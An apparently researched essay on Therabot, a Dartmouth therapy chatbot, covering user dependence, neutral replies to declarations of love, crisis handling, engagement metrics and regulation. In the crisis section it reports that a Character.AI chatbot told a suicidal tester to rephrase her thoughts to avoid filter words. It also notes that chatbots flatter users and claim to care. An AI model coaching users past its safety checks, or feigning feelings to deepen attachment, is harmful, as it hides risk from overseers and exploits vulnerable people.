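Dartmouth reported that use of Therabot rose in the middle of the night, so a user who cannot sleep and writes to it at 3 a.m. is not a rare case. The conversation probably displaces little human contact, since most people's friends are asleep. It helps if the user tries a technique, gets back to sleep, and writes on fewer nights as the weeks go by. Ideally, the user starts to remember the technique without picking up the phone. Participants in the Ash study told Hull and colleagues that they recalled specific things Ash had said and that it came to mind when they were distressed. The habit is harmful if the conversations keep the user awake, or if the user comes to believe that sleep is impossible without one. A sleep diary would be a better way to tell whether the habit helps or harms than a record of messages.

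A user who checks in several times a day with no problem in mind is more worrying. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how this changes over time, may reveal dependence better than session length. It also found that existing dependence questionnaires matched people's own accounts poorly, so a low score would not rule out dependence.

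Frequent use can also be just a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Check-ins with Therabot are probably harmless if the user can skip a day without discomfort and sees friends as much as before, and they may help if they remind the user to practice a skill. They are a bad sign if the user no longer enjoys them but feels uneasy without them, or now tells Therabot news they used to tell a friend.

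It also matters whether users check in for their own sake or for the chatbot's. Fang and colleagues note that people who depend emotionally on Replika, a companion chatbot, often see it as having needs and feelings that they must look after. A user who opens Therabot to report on their day is using it much like a diary, but one who feels guilty about leaving it alone has begun to treat it as a companion, whatever its developers intended.

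Finally, users may be upset when access ends, as Heinz believes some were when the trial closed. Some sadness is ordinary. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did so even though it took a little extra time. These participants were members of the general public who had talked with it for a few minutes each weekday. Many of Therabot's users had a further reason to be upset, because they were losing their only treatment.

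Disappointment over losing Therabot is no cause for concern if it fades within days and the user keeps practicing what they learned. Feeling unable to cope, or looking for a companion chatbot to fill the gap, would be more troubling. A return of symptoms is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the user had become dependent or that the treatment stopped too soon. One way to find out is to offer another effective treatment. Someone who mainly needs more help should be willing to consider it, while someone who depends on Therabot may want only Therabot. Heinz's team already ends each study with a formal hand-off, which would be a good time to make the offer.

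## How a therapy chatbot should respond to attachment

A companion chatbot might answer a user's "I love you" with "I love you too", but Therabot's developers have trained it not to. Jacobson told Hepburn that Therabot would instead say that this was interesting to hear and ask, "Can you tell me more about what makes you feel that way?" Therabot thus acknowledges the feeling without returning it and turns the conversation back to the user.

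Jacobson compares such declarations to transference, in which patients redirect feelings from other relationships onto a therapist. Someone whose father was always critical may hear criticism in a therapist's harmless remark, and someone who has gone unheard for years may fall in love with the first person who listens. Therapists try to learn from these feelings without acting on them. If a Therabot user explains that nobody else listens, the conversation can turn to who might listen and what stops the user from talking to them.

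He calls the therapist's side of this "technical neutrality". Psychoanalysts generally use the term for not taking sides in a patient's inner conflicts, but Jacobson means that therapists keep themselves and their feelings out of the conversation. Therabot presumably has no feelings to hold back, so for it the rule means not pretending to have any. An unrelated product, also called Therabot, took the opposite approach when Moe tried it. It told him "I genuinely care", which he did not believe, though a lonelier person might have.

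Although transference is Freud's idea, Jacobson told What's Your Problem? that Freud is overrated and that he is "a behaviorist at heart". He admires B. F. Skinner, who explained behavior by the rewards and punishments that follow it. Skinner's theory is also a reason not to return a user's affection, because "I love you too" is a reward that makes the user more likely to declare love again. But an interested question is also a reward, though a smaller one, and a user who gets one after every declaration may keep making them. Jacobson's example covers a single exchange, and it matters more whether Therabot has turned the conversation to the people in the user's life a few messages later.

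The question also doesn't mention that Therabot cannot love anyone back, so a hopeful user might think Therabot is just shy. Therabot could first say plainly that it is software. That would be more honest, but it might hurt a depressed person enough to make them give up on treatment. A trial could compare the two replies.

### Avatar, questions and exercises

The developers chose Therabot's name and appearance to keep people from mistaking it for a human. When Moe said the name sounded like something from *The Matrix*, Jacobson replied that the team had wanted to go "all in" on its being a bot. Its avatar is an animated robot, and he told Hepburn it should be "in their face". If someone asks whether it is a real therapist, it answers that it is an AI agent trained by Dartmouth researchers. Heinz told Valley News that the avatar should be warm enough for a person in distress to talk to, but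 never so convincing that they forget it is a bot.

Users grew attached to Therabot despite its cartoon robot avatar. The avatar can correct the belief that Therabot is human, but if Jacobson is right that everyone knew it was a bot, their affection did not depend on that belief. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had more trouble correcting his users. He kept telling people, including his own secretary, that the program did not understand them, and they insisted that it did. Therabot's avatar could even make attachment more likely, since Valley News likens it to a Pixar sidekick, and Pixar designs its sidekicks to be lovable.

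Therabot's questioning style addresses a different problem, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever a user says. Jacobson told Moe that constant validation resembles unconditional positive regard, a decades-old approach in which the therapist accepts the patient without judgment. He considers it a legitimate part of treatment, but not the best-supported technique. If a user writes that everyone at work hates them, a validating bot might say how painful that must be, while a Socratic one would ask what happened and whether any colleague had behaved differently. Jacobson prefers questions to contradiction because people are less defensive about conclusions they reach themselves. The method could also limit reliance on the app, since users can learn to ask themselves the questions without opening it.

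The exercises take users away from the conversation. Jacobson thinks smartphones have made people less happy on balance, and he wants Therabot to reach people on their phones but "push them to go and experience life". Exposure and behavioral activation both do this. In behavioral activation, users plan activities they dropped because of depression. The developers can also measure progress better by asking whether users did what they planned, such as going to a party, than by counting messages.

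The Dartmouth trial compared the whole of Therabot with a waitlist, so it cannot show whether any one of these rules works. The best evidence for technical neutrality comes from Kirk and colleagues' experiment, in which warm chatbots claimed to have feelings and made parting sadder for users. This supports Jacobson's decision not to have Therabot return affection, but the warm chatbots also differed from the cold ones in other ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the claimed feelings.

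### Engagement and endings

Heinz told Valley News, "We are never optimizing toward engagement for the sake of engagement." The team trains Therabot on expert-written replies. A developer who instead trains a model on users' ratings, or on how long they stay, may reward flattery. Heinz acknowledges that the language models underlying such systems can be "overly agreeable", so the expert dialogues have to counteract this.

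But the team treats heavy use as a success. Jacobson's slides for a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee, *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, list the six-hour average as "exceptional engagement", alongside the reductions in symptoms. Geisel School of Medicine quotes Heinz as saying that chatbot design should ideally encourage "sustained, meaningful interaction" in order to deliver therapy.

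Developers have a good reason to want people to use a therapy chatbot. Hepburn cites research in which only 4% of people who downloaded a mental health app were still using it 15 days later, and a treatment that people abandon can't help them much. But six hours of use during a depressive episode is different from six hours after recovery. Developers who want to prevent dependence also need to decide when use should fall, and Jacobson's slides include no such target.

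A study's end date determines when participants stop using Therabot, and Heinz's team plans a formal hand-off so that they do not simply lose it. A commercial product has no end date, so Therabot would need some equivalent of the way human therapists review progress with their patients and agree on when to finish. Perhaps it could suggest longer gaps between conversations once symptoms have stayed low for a while.

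### Staying in the conversation during a crisis

Therabot continues the conversation when a user mentions suicide. Separate software estimates the risk, distinguishing a stated intention to die soon from thoughts of death without intent, which are common among psychiatric patients. It also checks for signs of self-harm, violence toward others, and dangerous drug use or eating behavior. When it detects a crisis, a red button flashes in the app and lets the user contact 911, the 988 crisis line or Crisis Text Line. The software also pages the research team, who call or text the user. Therabot responds to what the user has said instead of sending a standard message, and the user can ignore the button, refuse the call and keep typing.

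Jacobson reasons that some people in crisis will talk to Therabot but nobody else, and that ending the conversation might leave them with no help. "I'd rather not withhold a resource that they are willing to engage with," he told Hepburn.

Hepburn's tests in mid-2025 support Jacobson. After a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI had tightened its safeguards to stop conversations that contained certain words. One of its chatbots advised her to avoid those words by rephrasing her thoughts, which would teach a suicidal user to hide them. The safeguard also failed to respond when she wrote of "thoughts of not wanting to be here". ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both responded to that sentence with crisis resources and a follow-up question. This is close to Therabot's approach, except that they have no staff who would call.

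The drawback of Jacobson's rule is that Therabot may become the only help a user accepts. Someone who refuses a call and then has a comforting conversation with Therabot may find the next call easier to refuse. After several such nights, the user could be relying on Therabot instead of the clinician they need. Jacobson's team warns that generative AI can endanger people in a crisis if no clinician oversees it, according to Dartmouth.

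Jacobson's rule still seems right during the emergency, when keeping the person in contact matters more than avoiding a bad habit. But Therabot should use that contact to bring in other people. It could ask why the call is hard to take, or help the user write a text to a friend. The user's bond with the chatbot could help here, because someone who ignores a flashing button might follow a suggestion from a chatbot they trust. If the same user keeps refusing calls, staff should treat the refusals themselves as a problem.

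The rule also depends on available staff. Researchers read every message in the first trial, but Jacobson told Hepburn that later trials would rely more on the software that classifies risk. If the software misses a crisis, no one will call the user, who will have only Therabot's replies.

### Prompts and phone data

The daily prompts work against the aim of limiting reliance. Users could ignore them, and some prompting makes sense when most people abandon mental health apps within days. But daily prompts encourage people to open the app whether or not they need it. The "just checking in" messages that surprised Jacobson seem less strange because the app had sent users check-in prompts every day for a month.

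Jacobson hopes Therabot will eventually step in unasked, using data from phones and wearable devices. He told What's Your Problem? that his field had spent about ten years learning to predict changes in symptoms from such data, and that his group had done about 40 studies. Therabot might learn that a user has slept badly for several nights and has not left home all week, and bring this up before it becomes a lasting pattern. He was still making the case in 2026, when he said in Geisel School of Medicine's *AI, Neuroscience, and Data Are Fueling Personalized Mental Health Care* that if you can predict the ups and downs of symptoms, "then you can deliver digital interventions at the right time".

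This could reduce reliance if Therabot messaged users only when they were getting worse. It could also increase reliance, because users would no longer have to notice a bad week or decide to ask for help, both of which they will need to do when they don't have Therabot. A chatbot that detects a sleepless night and asks about it will also seem to care, however neutral its wording.

Therabot could make better use of the data by showing users their own patterns, as Jacobson's first app did, and then prompting them less as they learn to spot the signs. He wrote that app, Mood Triggers, as a graduate student. It tracked people's moods alongside their sleep, steps and time out of the house. About 50,000 people installed it, and many told him they had learned something about themselves, for instance that their bad days were the ones they spent alone.

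The same data could help detect dependence that transcripts do not reveal. For example, a phone might record that a user was going out less while messaging the chatbot more. Collecting such data is also risky because it would reveal a great deal about vulnerable people. Jacobson says his team restricts access to it and that he would worry greatly about a breach.

### The company, its competitors and the law

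In an April 2025 episode of the podcast What's Your Problem?, Goldstein said that Jacobson was not making a company and had no money at stake. (The automatic transcript wrongly attributes these words to Jacobson.) Jacobson did not correct him. Later in the conversation, Jacobson said the team was considering philanthropic, nonprofit and for-profit ways of releasing Therabot. He said a for-profit structure would be "not for me to make money" but to make Therabot widely available and pay for its servers.

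A year later, Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026) credited Jacobson with working to license the technology, recruit managers, and secure funding and sublicensing for Therabot Labs, LLC, the company he co-founded with Heinz. The article does not give a founding date, so Goldstein's remark may well have been accurate when he made it. Jacobson now has a commercial interest in Therabot, which is relevant to his views on how it should work and how governments should regulate it.

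How the company charges could matter as much as who owns it, because it would earn more from patients who stay if it charged a monthly subscription instead of a fixed fee for a course of treatment. If another company ran Therabot under a sublicense, it would get the neutral replies, because they are part of the model's training, but it might write its own notifications and drop the hand-off.

OpenAI faces the same problem with a general-purpose product. In a 2024 report on GPT-4o, it named emotional reliance as a risk and gave "This is our last day together" as an example of language that might indicate a bond. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It distinguished healthy engagement from exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, much as Jacobson does. Dartmouth could similarly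 test how often Therabot stays neutral when users declare their love.

In his slides for the FDA, Jacobson proposes that regulators require therapy chatbots to have expert-reviewed training data, several layers of safety including crisis procedures, human oversight with an audit trail, and monitoring after release. The slides do not mention dependence, though monitoring after release could include it. Jacobson also opposes requiring a prescription for these chatbots, which he says would keep treatment out of reach for too many people. But if prescriptions expired, someone would at least have to ask whether the patient still needed the chatbot.

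Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking with a person. Like Therabot's avatar, the reminder is for users who mistake the chatbot for a person, and attached users may not be making that mistake. Vermont's H.816, signed in June 2026, allows patients to receive AI-written mental health advice only after a licensed professional has checked it, according to Valley News. The bill's sponsor was responding to reports of people harming themselves after using chatbots.

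New Hampshire State Senator Howard Pearl introduced SB 640 to regulate AI in services that require a professional license, especially mental health care, according to Citizens Count. Jacobson testified against the bill, which lawmakers later folded into a study committee, and discussed it on the Mental Health Evolution podcast in July 2026. According to the episode notes, Audible's *What the Research Actually Shows About AI Therapy with Dr. Nick Jacobson*, he objected that the bill would burden clinically tested tools with reviews and leave general-purpose chatbots untouched. He has a point about the gap, but the notes go too far in claiming that general-purpose chatbots have no crisis protocols, since Hepburn had found some in ChatGPT and Claude a year earlier. The notes also mention that Therabot is continually stress-tested for harmful replies, but they include no new rule for handling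 affection.

Vermont's requirement would be hard to meet if Therabot worked as it did in the trial, where it replied immediately and staff reviewed the messages later. If the law counts Therabot's replies as mental health advice, a user who wrote at 3 a.m. would have to wait for a clinician to approve the reply. That would limit constant access but also delay help in a crisis.
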